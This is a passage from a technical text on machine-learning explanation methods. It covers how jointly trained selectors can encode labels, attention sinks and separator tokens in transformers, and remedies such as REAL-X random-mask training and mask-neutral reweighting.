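BASE-X and REAL-X give the clearest comparison because the main difference between them is that REAL-X trains its predictor on random masks. Lemma 2 implies that the joint methods should never select the eleventh feature, and Jethani and colleagues attribute INVASE's exceptions to incomplete optimisation. L2X has no penalty for using all its allowed selections, so it can include the eleventh feature whenever it has one to spare. In the third dataset, each branch needs four features and L2X could select five, so it always had a spare. In the other two datasets, L2X could select four, and one of the branches needed all four. This is consistent with L2X selecting the eleventh feature much more often in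 the third dataset.

Judged by accuracy alone, the methods that left out the eleventh feature would have looked better. On the first dataset, INVASE had an AUROC of 0.803 with its own predictor, compared with 0.782 for REAL-X. With the independent evaluator, INVASE's AUROC fell to 0.740, while REAL-X's fell only to 0.774. However, features irrelevant to the label made up 10.7% of REAL-X's selections on that dataset, compared with 1.3% of INVASE's.

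### What changes without default tokens

A default token is available in every example, but a selector can extract a full stop or the word "yellow" only from a text that contains it. A code that uses ordinary words may therefore need groups of interchangeable words, such as the two groups of colours that Yu and colleagues suspected. The predictor must learn which group each word belongs to, and it may fail on words that were rare in training. With two default tokens, it has only two cases to learn.

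Ordinary words have meanings, so a code can build on a real but weak association. If yellow beers get slightly lower scores on average, a selector can make "yellow" a much stronger signal by extracting it mostly from negative reviews. Anyone checking the rationales would see a reasonable word with some connection to the label, whereas attention on padding or a stray letter would immediately look suspicious. The code is also harder to block. A programmer can mask default tokens to exclude them from attention, but masking colours or pixels could remove real evidence.

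Some words and pixels are default tokens or close to them. The unknown-word token always has the same vector and appears in many long reviews, so it is close to a default token, though its position varies. A pixel in the corner of an MNIST image is a default token because it is black in almost every example. Whether a selector can use it to encode a label depends on the masking. L2X multiplies each pixel by its mask entry, so if the data represents black as zero, a selected black pixel looks the same as a removed one. A marker that never occurs in the data, as in INVASE, distinguishes the two.

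The codes use different carriers but share a mechanism. The selector infers the label from the whole input, and the predictor trains only on what the selector shows it. Storek and colleagues add that a powerful selector gradually learns how the predictor responds, including quirks that people would not notice, and that nothing discourages it from exploiting them. They contrast their own BERT-based selector with an earlier one that scores each word using a fixed word vector and a single linear layer. The earlier selector gives a comma the same score in every review, so it can pick the comma in one review and not in another only because the competing words differ.

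## Attention to separators, padding and first tokens in pretrained transformers

Transformers stack many attention layers, and developers usually pretrain them on large amounts of unlabelled text. Many attend heavily to tokens that mean very little, as BERT does with commas, full stops and separator tokens. Bai and colleagues cite this as one of the puzzles that motivated their study and propose combinatorial shortcuts as a root cause. The rival explanation is that a transformer attends to such tokens when attending to others would add nothing useful.

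Each transformer layer contains several attention *heads*, which compute their weights separately. Every token has its own query, and the layer adds the heads' output to the token's existing vector. A head can therefore leave a token's vector almost unchanged by adding a vector close to zero. By contrast, the attention layer in Bai and colleagues' four-letter classifier was the only route from the review to the prediction, so if it had added nothing, the predictor would have had no information about the review.

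A code is still possible in BERT, since its layers train together and its attention weights vary from text to text. But BERT is pretrained without sentiment labels. It learns to predict hidden words and to judge whether one passage follows another, so any code would have to help with those tasks.

### BERT's separator token

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) ran BERT on 1,000 pieces of Wikipedia text. Most inputs were 128 tokens long and contained two separators, which would together get about 1.6% of the attention if BERT divided it evenly. In layers 6 to 10 of 12, the separators got more than half of the attention.

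Clark and colleagues found that separators give more than 90% of their attention to themselves and each other. Other heads are therefore probably not attending to separators to read a summary of the passage, since the separators would have to attend to the whole passage to collect one.

The behaviour of individual heads fits the idle-head explanation better. One head in layer 8 links direct objects to their verbs and picks the right verb 86.8% of the time. In "She quickly opened the box", it would link "box" to "opened". "Quickly" isn't a direct object, so the head has no verb to link it to, but the attention weights must still add up to 1. For words that aren't nouns, this head mostly attends to a separator. Clark and colleagues call this a "no-op", a programming term for an instruction that does nothing.

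Clark and colleagues then measured how much BERT's loss on masked words changes when each attention weight changes slightly. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to separators becomes high, the gradients for the weights on separators were very small. They conclude that attending more or less to a separator hardly changes BERT's output.

This is good evidence against a code that relies on the separator's own value vector, but weaker evidence against one that works by shrinking the other tokens' contributions. The gradient for one attention weight holds the others fixed, whereas in a softmax, raising one weight lowers the others. Suppose the separator's value is 0, the words' values average 1, and the separator and the words each get half the weight, so the output is 0.5. Raising the separator's weight to 0.6 while holding the others fixed leaves the output at 0.5. In a softmax, the words'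 total weight falls to 0.4, and the output falls to 0.4 as well.

### Weighting attention by the size of the value vector

A large weight on a tiny vector contributes little. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore measured the length of what each token adds to a head's output,

‖α f(x)‖

where α is the attention weight and f(x) is the token's value vector after the head's final linear transformation. They used 992 of the Wikipedia sequences that Clark and colleagues had prepared. By weight alone, separators and punctuation again dominated. By this new measure, their contribution was generally small.

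Kobayashi and colleagues also calculated the rank correlation between the attention weight α and the length of the vector f(x), which was −0.69 for separators, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for ordinary words. For separators, the two factors largely cancel out, which explains how a token can get heavy attention in BERT and still contribute little to the output. Common words in general had shorter vectors than rare ones but didn't get less attention.

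The −0.69 figure pools all 144 heads, so it partly reflects that the heads with the most attention on separators have short vectors for them. It doesn't show whether the attention weight in a given head varies with the meaning of the text. Even if a separator's vector is short, attention to it could still encode a label by reducing the share of attention left for the words.

A head can also be idle when the value vector of the token it mostly attends to isn't negligible. *Contribution Weights* (2026) reports that in language models, the value vectors of heavily attended but uninformative tokens point against those of meaningful tokens. For example, if such a token gets 90% of the weight and words whose values average 1 get the other 10%, the words contribute 0.1 to the output. A value of −0.1 on the uninformative token contributes −0.09, which reduces the output to 0.01.

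### First tokens as attention sinks

Language models that generate text attend heavily to the first token, whatever it is. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, named such tokens *attention sinks*. The team noticed these sinks while trying to run models on texts too long to hold in memory. Keeping only the keys and values of the most recent tokens failed as soon as the first tokens dropped out.

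They measured the failure by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between. On a book of 65,000 tokens, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 when it kept only the latest 1,024 tokens, and 5.40 when it kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020. Replacing the first four tokens with line breaks gave a perplexity of 5.60, so the model needed something in those positions, but it made little difference which tokens they were.

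Xiao and colleagues attribute the collapse to the softmax, not to vital information in the first tokens. If a sink with 90% of the weight disappears, every other token's weight grows tenfold, and a head that had produced almost no output now produces a large one. They argue that first tokens become sinks because every later token can attend to them.

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, tested this explanation by changing the attention layer. They trained models of about 60 million parameters and counted the heads in which the first token received more than 30% of the attention on average. In some models, they gave each head an extra key that belonged to no token, paired with a value they could choose.

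| Attention layer | Heads with a sink on the first token | Heads with a sink on the extra key | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 18.2% | – | 3.73 |
| Extra key, value fixed at zero | 0.0% | 73.3% | 3.72 |
| Extra key, fixed value of length 20 | 25.9% | 1.5% | 3.71 |
| Sigmoid, weights need not add up to 1 | 0.4% | – | 3.70 |

An extra key with no content replaced the first token as the sink, and the model predicted text just as well. When Gu and colleagues gave this key a long, constant value vector, attention moved back to the first token. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the sink's value carries a code, because later layers could detect a long, constant vector most easily. The result makes sense if the heads need a token that can take attention without much effect on their output, since the model can learn to keep the first token's value short.

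The sigmoid result supports the same conclusion. A sigmoid turns each score into a weight between 0 and 1 independently of the others, so a head can give every token a low weight. In models with a billion parameters, switching to sigmoid reduced the share of heads with a sink from 45.1% to 2.5%, while the loss rose slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10.

Gu and colleagues also compared text from 17 sources and found that the type of text hardly affected the number of sinks. But they counted a head as a sink whenever its average attention to the first token passed 30%, so a head that gave the first token 35% in one kind of text and 90% in another would count the same in both.

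*Gated attention* gives each head a learned factor that can scale its output towards zero. The subtitle of *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* describes the design as "attention-sink-free", as the idle-head explanation predicts. However, *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) notes that heads with a gate may still use some tokens to absorb unneeded attention, and suggests looking for tokens with high attention weights and short value vectors. *What Are You Sinking?* (Ruscio et al., 2025) offers another explanation, in which sinks give the model a stable reference point for the directions of its vectors.

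### Padding that nobody masked

The work on sinks also suggests that attention could spread over padding tokens at the start of an input if a programmer forgets to mask them. Gu and colleagues gave models inputs made of a single repeated token. In the Llama and Mistral models, the share of heads with a sink on the first token fell to zero. They prove that with the position encodings these models use, identical tokens at the start of an input get identical internal vectors, so each one has the properties of a sink and the attention spreads over all of them.

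Unmasked padding at the start of a text would be such a row. Suppose a single first token gets 80% of a head's attention and the words share 20%. If ten padding tokens with the same score replaced that first token, the words' share would fall to 2.4%. This calculation ignores the effect of distance on scores, and Gu and colleagues did not test padding. But it shows how the output for a text could change with the amount of padding, and so with the length of the other texts in its batch.

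Padding at the end is less of a problem in models where each token can attend only to earlier ones, provided the programmer reads the prediction from the last real token. In BERT, tokens attend in both directions, so unmasked padding anywhere in the input can affect every word.

### Sinks that carry information

Besides absorbing attention, some sinks "tag" the tokens that attend to them, according to Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025) in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*. They studied a head in the language model Phi-3 Medium that had two sinks. Some later tokens attended to one and some to the other. In the head's output, the tokens were grouped by the sink they had attended to, and a similar grouping was visible 14 layers later.

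They show how a tag can be useful with a small artificial task, in which a network sees numbers on either side of a separator and must average those that come after it. For the input 7, 2, separator, 4, 6, the answer is 5. They construct a two-layer solution:

1. In the first layer, every number after the separator puts nearly all its attention on the separator. The separator's value adds a large tag to each of these numbers but leaves the number itself unchanged.
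2. In the second layer, the last token attends equally to all the tagged numbers and ignores the rest, so its output is their average.

Attention to the separator indicates which numbers the next layer should use, even though the separator is the same in every example. This resembles the code with A and B, but it encodes position instead of a class label. An attention map of the first layer would show attention only to the separator, although the answer depends on the numbers.

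It is less certain that Phi-3 needs its tags. Zhang and colleagues compared methods that shrink the model by half, and found that when a method destroyed some sinks, the shrunken model benefited less from worked examples in the prompt. But these methods also change many other things in the model. A later version of the paper, *Attention Sinks*, reports that separate classifiers could extract information from the tags, such as whether a statement is true. This shows that the tags contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Zhang and colleagues apply their account to sinks later in the text, and believe that the earlier explanations are right about the first token.

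Sinks that form in later layers are also more varied. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes tokens in a DeepSeek model that behave normally up to layer 22 and then become sinks. These tokens vary with the text, whereas the first token is always in the same place.

Attention to sinks can vary with a label even if no part of the model has learned to signal it. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, trained a simple classifier to predict whether a model's answer was false, using only the attention on the strongest sinks in each head. They tested four models on seven sets of questions and report better results than earlier attention-based detectors in most cases. The classifier relied mainly on sinks with long value vectors. Many of the sinks ranked third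 or lower in strength were tokens in the model's answer, not in the question.

These sinks may affect what the model writes, but Binkowski and colleagues do not claim that they cause false answers. The attention could simply be a symptom, and the language model was never trained to produce attention patterns for their classifier to use.

Experimenters can also put information into a sink deliberately. *SinkTrack* (2026) writes information about the context into the placeholder at the start of the input, so that later tokens can use it. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) reports consistent gains from adding information to sinks in models that process sound and video. It also set the largest entry of the sinks' keys to zero, which reduced attention to the sinks and made the models perform worse. The sinks may have carried useful information,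 or the heads may just have lost a way to add little to the output.

### Background patches and register tokens

Image transformers divide a picture into patches and treat each patch as a token. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) classifies patches of plain background as attention sinks because they receive a lot of attention but contain little information about the picture.

In later layers, though, these tokens may carry a lot of information. Darcet and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), found that large image transformers reuse some background patches as storage. The vectors at these positions become unusually long, and they hold less information about their own patch than other vectors do and more about the whole image. When Darcet and colleagues trained the models with *register tokens*, extra tokens that correspond to no part of the image, the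 long vectors moved to the registers and the attention maps became cleaner.

Like a default token, a register is the same for every image when it enters the network, but its vector then changes from layer to layer as it collects information. If an image shows a dog, a classifier that attends to the register can get the label "dog" from the register's content, even if the attention weight never changes. In a combinatorial shortcut, the content stays the same and the attention weight carries the label. BERT's separators seem to differ from registers because they attend mostly to themselves and so have little chance to collect information.

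In each case, the token highlighted in an attention map isn't the evidence, so readers of the map face much the same problem. The remedies differ, because holding the attention weights constant would remove a code but leave a register's information intact.

### A test that separates an idle head from a code

Researchers can distinguish these explanations in a classifier by measuring whether attention to the empty token varies with the label, whether the token's value vector affects the output, and whether the classes still differ in the output when the attention weight on that token is fixed at its average. No single measurement is enough. For example, a head that attends to criticism will attend more to the separator in positive reviews, where there is less criticism, so its attention to the separator will vary with the label even though it does not serve as a code for the label.

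The table shows three invented heads. Each gives the separator 10% of its attention in negative reviews and 90% in positive ones, an average of 50%, and splits the rest among the words. In the last column, the separator always gets 50%, and the words' weights are rescaled to sum to the other 50%. Each pair of numbers lists negative reviews first.

| Head | Separator's value | Words' values | Normal output | Separator's value set to zero | Separator's weight fixed at 50% |
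|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle unless it finds criticism | 0 | 1, 0 | 0.9, 0 | 0.9, 0 | 0.5, 0 |
| Code in the separator's value | −1 | 0, 0 | −0.1, −0.9 | 0, 0 | −0.5, −0.5 |
| Code in the words' share | 0 | 1, 1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Fixing the weight changes the output of all three heads, so a change alone is not evidence of a code. The idle head's output still differs between the two classes, because that difference comes from the words, but the differences produced by the two codes disappear. Setting the separator's value to zero then shows which kind of code a head used. Testing a register also requires swapping its value with the one from another image and checking whether the prediction changes accordingly.

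Each of the main studies covers only part of this test:

| Study | Does attention vary with a label? | Does the value vector affect the output? | Weight fixed at its average? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, four letters | Yes, strongly | Not checked | No |
| Clark and colleagues | Not checked | Very little, judging by gradients | No |
| Kobayashi and colleagues | Not checked | Contribution to the head's output is small | No |
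| Xiao and colleagues | Not checked | Not checked separately; replacing the tokens changes little | No, they removed the tokens |
| Gu and colleagues | Number of sinks barely varies with the type of text | A value of zero works equally well | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Not checked; it varies between tokens | Yes, it groups the tokens | No, they compressed the model |
| Binkowski and colleagues | Yes, with whether an answer is false | Correlation only | No |

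*Let That Sink In* (He and Liu, 2025), which is self-published, comes closest to the missing intervention. He and Liu halved the attention on the sink token in every layer, and the sink no longer formed. This suggests that early attention to the token helps turn it into a sink. Halving wouldn't reveal whether that attention encodes the label, though, because weights of 10% and 90% would become 5% and 45%, which still differ between the classes.

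The attention pattern alone can't replace an intervention. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) study small transformers that learn to match brackets. They prove that a network can still do the task when the attention in one layer is almost random, or when all its attention is completely even.

*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* trained GPT-2 on film reviews in which certain actors' names were linked to a label. It then ran the model on the same review with a linked name and with a neutral one, and copied selected internal values from one run to the other. Copying only the values on the suspected route reproduced 57% of the drop in accuracy that a misleading name caused in positive reviews. A similar intervention on separators could copy only the attention weights.

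Idle heads are the better explanation for BERT's attention to separators and for first-token sinks, on present evidence. The small gradients, the short value vectors and the success of a key with no content all support this explanation, and the four-letter experiment doesn't show that BERT's attention has the same cause. But these results come from pretrained models, which had no class labels to encode. The test would be most useful on a model fine-tuned for classification, such as BERT trained to classify reviews, because fine-tuning trains every layer on the labels and previously idle heads could start to encode them.

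## Training the predictor on random masks

One way to prevent a code is to train the predictor on random masks. The selector must then use a predictor that could not have learned to associate A with either label.

### Random attention pretraining

Bai and colleagues call their version *random attention pretraining*. It has four steps:

1. Put a generator of random masks in place of the attention layer.
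2. Train the predictor to output the label from the randomly masked inputs.
3. Freeze the predictor, so that its parameters no longer change.
4. Replace the generator with a trainable attention layer, and train only that layer.

The second step works like a medical trial that assigns treatments by lot. Suppose the mask M shows the features in subset v, and they have the values a. By Bayes' rule, the probability of label y is

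P(y | x_v = a, M = v) = P(y | x_v = a) · P(M = v | x_v = a, y) / P(M = v | x_v = a)

If M is independent of the input and the label, both probabilities of the mask equal P(M = v) and cancel. This leaves P(y | x_v = a), the probability of the label given only the visible content. The usual loss is lowest on average when the predictor outputs exactly this probability, so with enough data and capacity it learns an unbiased estimate of E(Y | X ⊙ M). The mask has to be independent of the input as well as the label. If the generator showed A whenever a review contained "superb", the predictor could infer from the mask that the review contained "superb" even when that word was hidden.

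Freezing the predictor keeps its estimates unbiased while the attention layer trains. Suppose the frozen predictor gives a 50% chance of a positive review when it sees only A or only B, and 90% when it sees only "superb". For a positive review, the loss is 0.69 with either letter and 0.11 with "superb", so training moves the attention layer towards "superb". If the predictor were still learning, its new examples would come from the attention layer. If that layer happened to prefer A in positive reviews, the predictor would learn to treat A as a sign of a positive review, and the feedback of joint training would start again.

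### REAL-X

REAL-X, which Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) introduced together with EVAL-X, applies the same idea to hard selection. It has two objectives. The first is the same as EVAL-X's, and trains the predictor q, with parameters θ, on masks r drawn by coin flips. The second trains the selector f, with parameters β:

max over β of E_{x,y} E_s [ log q(y | m(x, s); θ) − λ‖s‖₀ ], with each sⱼ drawn from Bernoulli(f_β(x)ⱼ)

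The selector uses the input x to give each feature its own probability of appearing in the mask s. The term ‖s‖₀ is the number of selected features, so each one adds a penalty of λ. Sampling a mask has no useful gradient, so REAL-X estimates one from the sampled selections and uses a smooth approximation to reduce the noise in that estimate.

At every training step, REAL-X draws both kinds of mask for a batch of examples. It updates the predictor using only r, and the selector using the predictor's response to s, so the predictor never learns from the selector's masks even though the two networks train together.

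As *Explainability as statistical inference* points out, the predictor's loss doesn't depend on the selector, so training the predictor to convergence first is equivalent to alternating between the two. Bai and colleagues' procedure could therefore use either order, provided the predictor is never trained on the selector's masks. Jethani and colleagues tried both orders on their three artificial datasets, and the AUROC from EVAL-X differed by at most 0.004.

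An alternative that takes less compute might be to train several joint models and keep the one that scores best with EVAL-X. Jethani and colleagues object that if the best solution to the joint objective encodes the label, this works only when training fails to find that solution.

### Results on digits and chest X-rays

On MNIST, REAL-X reached 93.8% accuracy with its own predictor and 86.7% with EVAL-X, while the joint methods lost far more accuracy with EVAL-X. REAL-X selected pixels along the whole digit or in areas that help tell digits apart.

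Jethani and colleagues also tested the methods on 5,600 chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. Doctors diagnose this condition by comparing the heart's greatest width with the width of the chest cavity, so a good explanation should show the edges of both. They trained the networks on 5,000 images, used 300 to choose settings, and used the other 300 for testing. The selectors picked blocks of 16 by 16 pixels. For each method, they chose the setting that selected the fewest blocks while keeping accuracy within 5% of the 78.0% that a network reached on whole images.

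Two radiologists then looked at the selections for 50 test images, with the four methods in random order. They judged which selections gave enough information for a diagnosis and ranked them from 1 (best) to 4, with ties allowed.

| Method | Accuracy, own predictor | Accuracy, EVAL-X | AUROC, own predictor | AUROC, EVAL-X | Radiologists' average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 75.0% | 70.3% | 0.838 | 0.777 | 1.08 |
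| BASE-X | 74.3% | 51.7% | 0.818 | 0.595 | 2.29 |
| INVASE | 74.3% | 52.3% | 0.819 | 0.548 | 2.85 |
| L2X | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.848 | 0.581 | 3.57 |

The methods score almost the same when evaluated with their own predictors, but the three joint methods do little better than guessing when evaluated with EVAL-X. An accuracy near 50% on 300 images has a standard error of about three percentage points, so REAL-X's 16-point lead over L2X is too large to be chance.

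*Learning Accurate ML Explanations with Real-X and Eval-X* concludes from these scores that all three joint methods encoded their predictions. But part of the drop could have occurred because EVAL-X had little training on sparse selections. The comparison also favours REAL-X because its selector was trained with the same kind of predictor as the evaluator.

The radiologists' ranking doesn't have this bias. They put REAL-X first, or tied for first, nearly every time, giving it an average rank of 1.08. However, they judged whether the visible regions would help a doctor, not whether the predictor relied on them. The ranking also doesn't adjust for how much of the image each method showed. REAL-X did best on both tests, but the order of the other methods differed. BASE-X came second with the radiologists despite having the lowest accuracy with EVAL-X.

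### The cost of covering all masks

The number of possible masks doubles with each added feature. On the artificial datasets with 11 features, Jethani and colleagues trained for 1,000 passes through 10,000 examples, so each of the 2,048 possible masks appeared nearly 5,000 times on average. On MNIST, 500 passes through 60,000 images produce 30 million random masks out of about 10²³⁶ possible ones, so the predictor has to generalise from a tiny sample.

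Most of these masks are also useless as explanations. Bai and colleagues note that because pretraining has to explore all masks evenly, it may estimate a complicated E(Y | X ⊙ M) badly. If only one training mask in 1,000 resembles those the selector will eventually use, raising the loss on those masks by 0.5 raises the average loss by 0.0005, so training puts little pressure on a predictor with limited capacity to be accurate on them.

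How much this matters depends on the data. Bai and colleagues argue that people can often guess the sentiment of a text from a few random words, but not the content of a picture from a few random pixels. This fits their tests, where pretraining worked well on reviews and poorly on handwritten digits. They also found that pretraining works better with powerful predictors. They warn against layers that behave differently during training and use, such as dropout, which switches off random parts of a network only during training. Such layers can distort the probabilities that the selector depends on.

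Even with few features, a single network may not learn every subset well. On the first artificial dataset, REAL-X's selections had an AUROC of 0.774 when evaluated with EVAL-X and 0.798 when evaluated with the separate models that Jethani and colleagues trained for each subset. Every subset had appeared thousands of times in training, so a lack of examples can't explain the difference.

Ellinson and colleagues make a similar criticism of REAL-X, whose predictor must be flexible enough to handle any subset of features. They compared REAL-X with INVASE on six tasks where they knew which features determined the label. They ran each task twice, once with independent random features and once with strongly correlated features from credit records. Tasks 4 to 6 include a switch feature, like temperature in the café example. The table shows the median percentage of relevant features that each method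 found over 20 runs.

| Task | Switch feature | REAL-X, independent | INVASE, independent | REAL-X, credit records | INVASE, credit records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | No | 100 | 100 | 49 | 100 |
| 3 | No | 82 | 91 | 63 | 98 |
| 4 | Yes | 98 | 90 | 63 | 58 |
| 5 | Yes | 88 | 83 | 79 | 80 |
| 6 | Yes | 91 | 90 | 48 | 73 |

With independent features, REAL-X did better than INVASE on all three tasks with a switch feature. It always selected the switch, while INVASE selected it only about half the time. REAL-X had no such advantage on tasks 1 to 3, which have no switch. The relevant features in those tasks are the same for every example, so INVASE's predictor can specialise in one subset, while REAL-X's has to learn every subset. This may explain the large gaps on the credit records, although the strength of each method's penalty also affects how many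 features it selects. REAL-X also trained faster on the artificial data, typically taking 76 seconds compared with 79 minutes for INVASE.

### Drawing masks of every size

Masks drawn by coin flips rarely show as few features as most explanations do. *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (2026) uses a newer sampling scheme for its feature selection experiments, which require predictions from arbitrary subsets of features. For each training example, the scheme draws a number u uniformly between 0 and 1, then hides each feature with probability u. It also hides all the features in 5% of cases and shows all of them in 15%.

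This scheme makes every number of visible features from 0 to n equally likely, except that 0 and n get extra weight. For a text with 400 positions, about one mask in 500 keeps exactly ten, compared with about one in 10¹⁰¹ if a fair coin flip decided whether to keep each position.

The predictor also receives the mask as input. With a jointly trained selector, this would directly give it the selector's encoding of the label, but a random mask contains no information about the label. It only helps the predictor distinguish a hidden feature from one whose value is zero.

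The scheme trains the predictor on small selections but doesn't reduce their number, and most of them still leave out the words that matter. *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* doubles the maximum number of passes through the data for this kind of training. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it also replaces the trainable network on top of the image features with a single linear layer to keep the computation manageable. This makes the predictor less flexible, and a predictor for arbitrary subsets particularly needs flexibility.

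Soft attention has a similar problem. Bai and colleagues ask for completely random masks but don't specify the distribution. If the weights for the nine positions in the four-letter experiment were drawn uniformly from all possible sets that add up to 1, only about one mask in 1,000 would give any position 68% or more, and 68% was A's average weight in positive reviews with sum pooling. An attention layer trained afterwards could easily produce weights in a range that was rare in the frozen predictor's training.

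### Errors in a frozen predictor

Bai and colleagues write that interpretability "is guaranteed" once the predictor has been trained without bias and the attention layer is trained alone. This holds only if the predictor's estimate is perfect, because the selector optimises against the actual predictor, including its mistakes.

Suppose the predictor gives a 55% chance of a positive review when it sees A, although the true figure is 50%. Showing A for a positive review then lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.60. Because the predictor is frozen, this error can't grow as it can in joint training, and a word such as "superb" would still lower the loss much more. But a selector with a huge number of possible masks can search for the ones where the predictor's error most favors the correct label. If the input contains little real evidence, exploiting those errors may be the selector's best way to lower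 the loss.

REAL-X's results on MNIST suggest that this happens. Its predictor and EVAL-X have the same training objective, so if both were perfect, they would agree about every selection. Instead, accuracy falls from 93.8% with the predictor to 86.7% with EVAL-X. The selector probably learned to exploit errors specific to its own predictor, though EVAL-X could also be the weaker network. Testing both networks on the same randomly chosen pixels would separate these explanations. If they were equally accurate, the selector would be the likely cause of the gap.

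A second predictor with different starting values can expose such errors, but not errors that both predictors share. In the four-letter experiment, for example, every predictor receives the same fixed word vectors. After pretraining with sum pooling, the letter C still received 20.2% of the attention in negative reviews and 2.3% in positive ones. The frozen predictor may have treated C as slightly negative, or the attention layer may have put weight on C because it did no harm there when the first five words of a negative review were unhelpful.

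Even with a perfect predictor, the choice of features can reveal something about the features left out. In the three-feature example from Puli and colleagues, c determines whether a or b matters. With a perfect predictor trained on random masks, the loss is 0.44 if the selector shows only whichever of a and b matters, and 0.33 if it also shows c. REAL-X adds λ to the loss for each selected feature. At λ = 0.05, the totals are 0.49 without c and 0.43 with it, so the selector should include c. At λ = 0.15, they are 0.59 and 0.63, so it should leave c out. The predictor can't use this encoding of c, but anyone who knows the selector's rule can infer c from whether the explanation shows a or b.

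## Reweighting examples so that the mask does not predict the label

Random masks train the predictor mostly on selections that would never appear in an explanation. Bai and colleagues propose a second remedy, *mask-neutral learning*, which trains the predictor on the selector's masks but changes how much each example counts. If a mask usually comes with positive reviews, the few negative reviews with that mask count for more, until the mask no longer predicts the label.

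### How much each example counts

Training multiplies the loss of each example by an *instance weight*

w = P(y) / P(y | m)

where P(y) is the share of all examples with label y, and P(y | m) is the share among examples with mask m. Instance weights apply to whole reviews and are separate from the attention weights within a review.

Suppose half of all reviews are positive, but 90 of the 100 reviews whose mask shows only the letter A are positive. Among these 100, each positive review gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and each negative one a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, so the 90 positive reviews count for 50 and so do the 10 negative ones. A predictor that sees only A then minimizes its average loss by giving a 50% chance that the review is positive, as it would after training on random masks.

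The drawback is that half of the loss now depends on ten reviews, so anything peculiar to those ten has a large effect. Statisticians measure this with the *effective sample size*, (Σw)² / Σw², which *On the implied weights of linear regression for causal inference* (2021) traces to Kish in 1965 and describes as the number of units that effectively contribute to a weighted sample. *Logistic Regression Equivalent Weights for Survey Inference* (2026) notes that multiplying all the weights by the same constant leaves it unchanged, so it depends only on their relative sizes. In the example, it is 100² / (90 × 0.56² + 10 × 5²), or about 36.

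| Positive reviews among 100 with the same mask | Weight of each positive review | Weight of each negative review | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 60 | 0.83 | 1.25 | 96 |
| 90 | 0.56 | 5 | 36 |
| 99 | 0.51 | 50 | 4 |

If all 100 reviews are positive, reweighting cannot help, because there are no negative reviews to weight more heavily. The untreated classifier in the four-letter experiment was close to this point, since A received most of the attention in positive reviews and almost none in negative ones. Weighting therefore has to work before a code is established. At 60 positive reviews in 100, the correction has almost no drawback, and it keeps the predictor from learning to treat A as a positive sign, so the feedback that would have taken the selector from 60% to 90% never starts.

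People who use such weights often cap them. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) tries caps from 3 to 20 to keep a few examples from dominating training. With a cap of 3, the ten negative reviews in the example would count for 30 against 50 for the positive ones. The effective sample size would rise from 36 to 54, but the predictor would learn to give a 62.5% chance of a positive review when the mask is A, so part of the code would remain.

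### Why the weighted loss is unbiased

Bai and colleagues describe the problem as one of biased sampling. They imagine a *mask-neutral distribution* Q of texts, labels and masks, in which the mask does not predict the label. An example from Q reaches the training data only if an indicator S equals 1, and the examples that get through form the distribution P that the attention layer actually produces. The proof needs four assumptions:

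1. P(·) = Q(· | S = 1). The training data are the examples from Q that got through.
2. Q(Y | M) = Q(Y). In Q, the mask does not predict the label.
3. Q(S = 1 | X, Y, M) = Q(S = 1 | Y, M) > 0. Given the label and the mask, the text has no further effect on whether an example gets through, and every combination of label and mask has some chance.
4. P(M) = Q(M) and P(Y) = Q(Y). Each mask and each label is as common in P as in Q.

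The aim is to show that w equals Q(x, y, m) / P(x, y, m), which is how much more common an example is in Q than in the training data. Assumptions 4 and 1 allow the weight to be written in terms of Q:

w = P(y) / P(y | m) = Q(y) / Q(y | m, S = 1)

Bayes' rule expands the denominator:

Q(y | m, S = 1) = Q(S = 1 | y, m) · Q(y | m) / Q(S = 1 | m)

By assumption 2, Q(y | m) equals Q(y), which cancels with the numerator of w. By assumption 4, the mask alone has no effect on whether an example gets through, so Q(S = 1 | m) equals Q(S = 1). This leaves

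w = Q(S = 1) / Q(S = 1 | y, m)

so a combination of label and mask that seldom gets through has a large weight. Assumption 3 makes it possible to add x to the condition in the denominator, and Bayes' rule then gives

Q(S = 1 | x, y, m) = P(x, y, m) · Q(S = 1) / Q(x, y, m)

Substituting this into the previous formula gives w = Q(x, y, m) / P(x, y, m). For any predictor f and any loss L, it follows that

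E_P[ w · L(f(x ⊙ m), y) ] = Σ P · (Q / P) · L = Σ Q · L = E_Q[ L(f(x ⊙ m), y) ]

where the sums run over all combinations of x, y and m. The weighted loss on the biased data therefore equals, on average, the ordinary loss on mask-neutral data.

The last step is the standard argument for importance weighting, a general method for learning about one distribution from samples of another. The rest comes from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2020), which used the same weights to stop classifiers from treating words such as "gay" as signs of abuse. In that paper's data, 57.4% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic, compared with 9.6% of all comments. The formula gives comments containing the word a weight of 0.17 if they are toxic and 2.1 if they are not.

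### When the text affects the choice of mask

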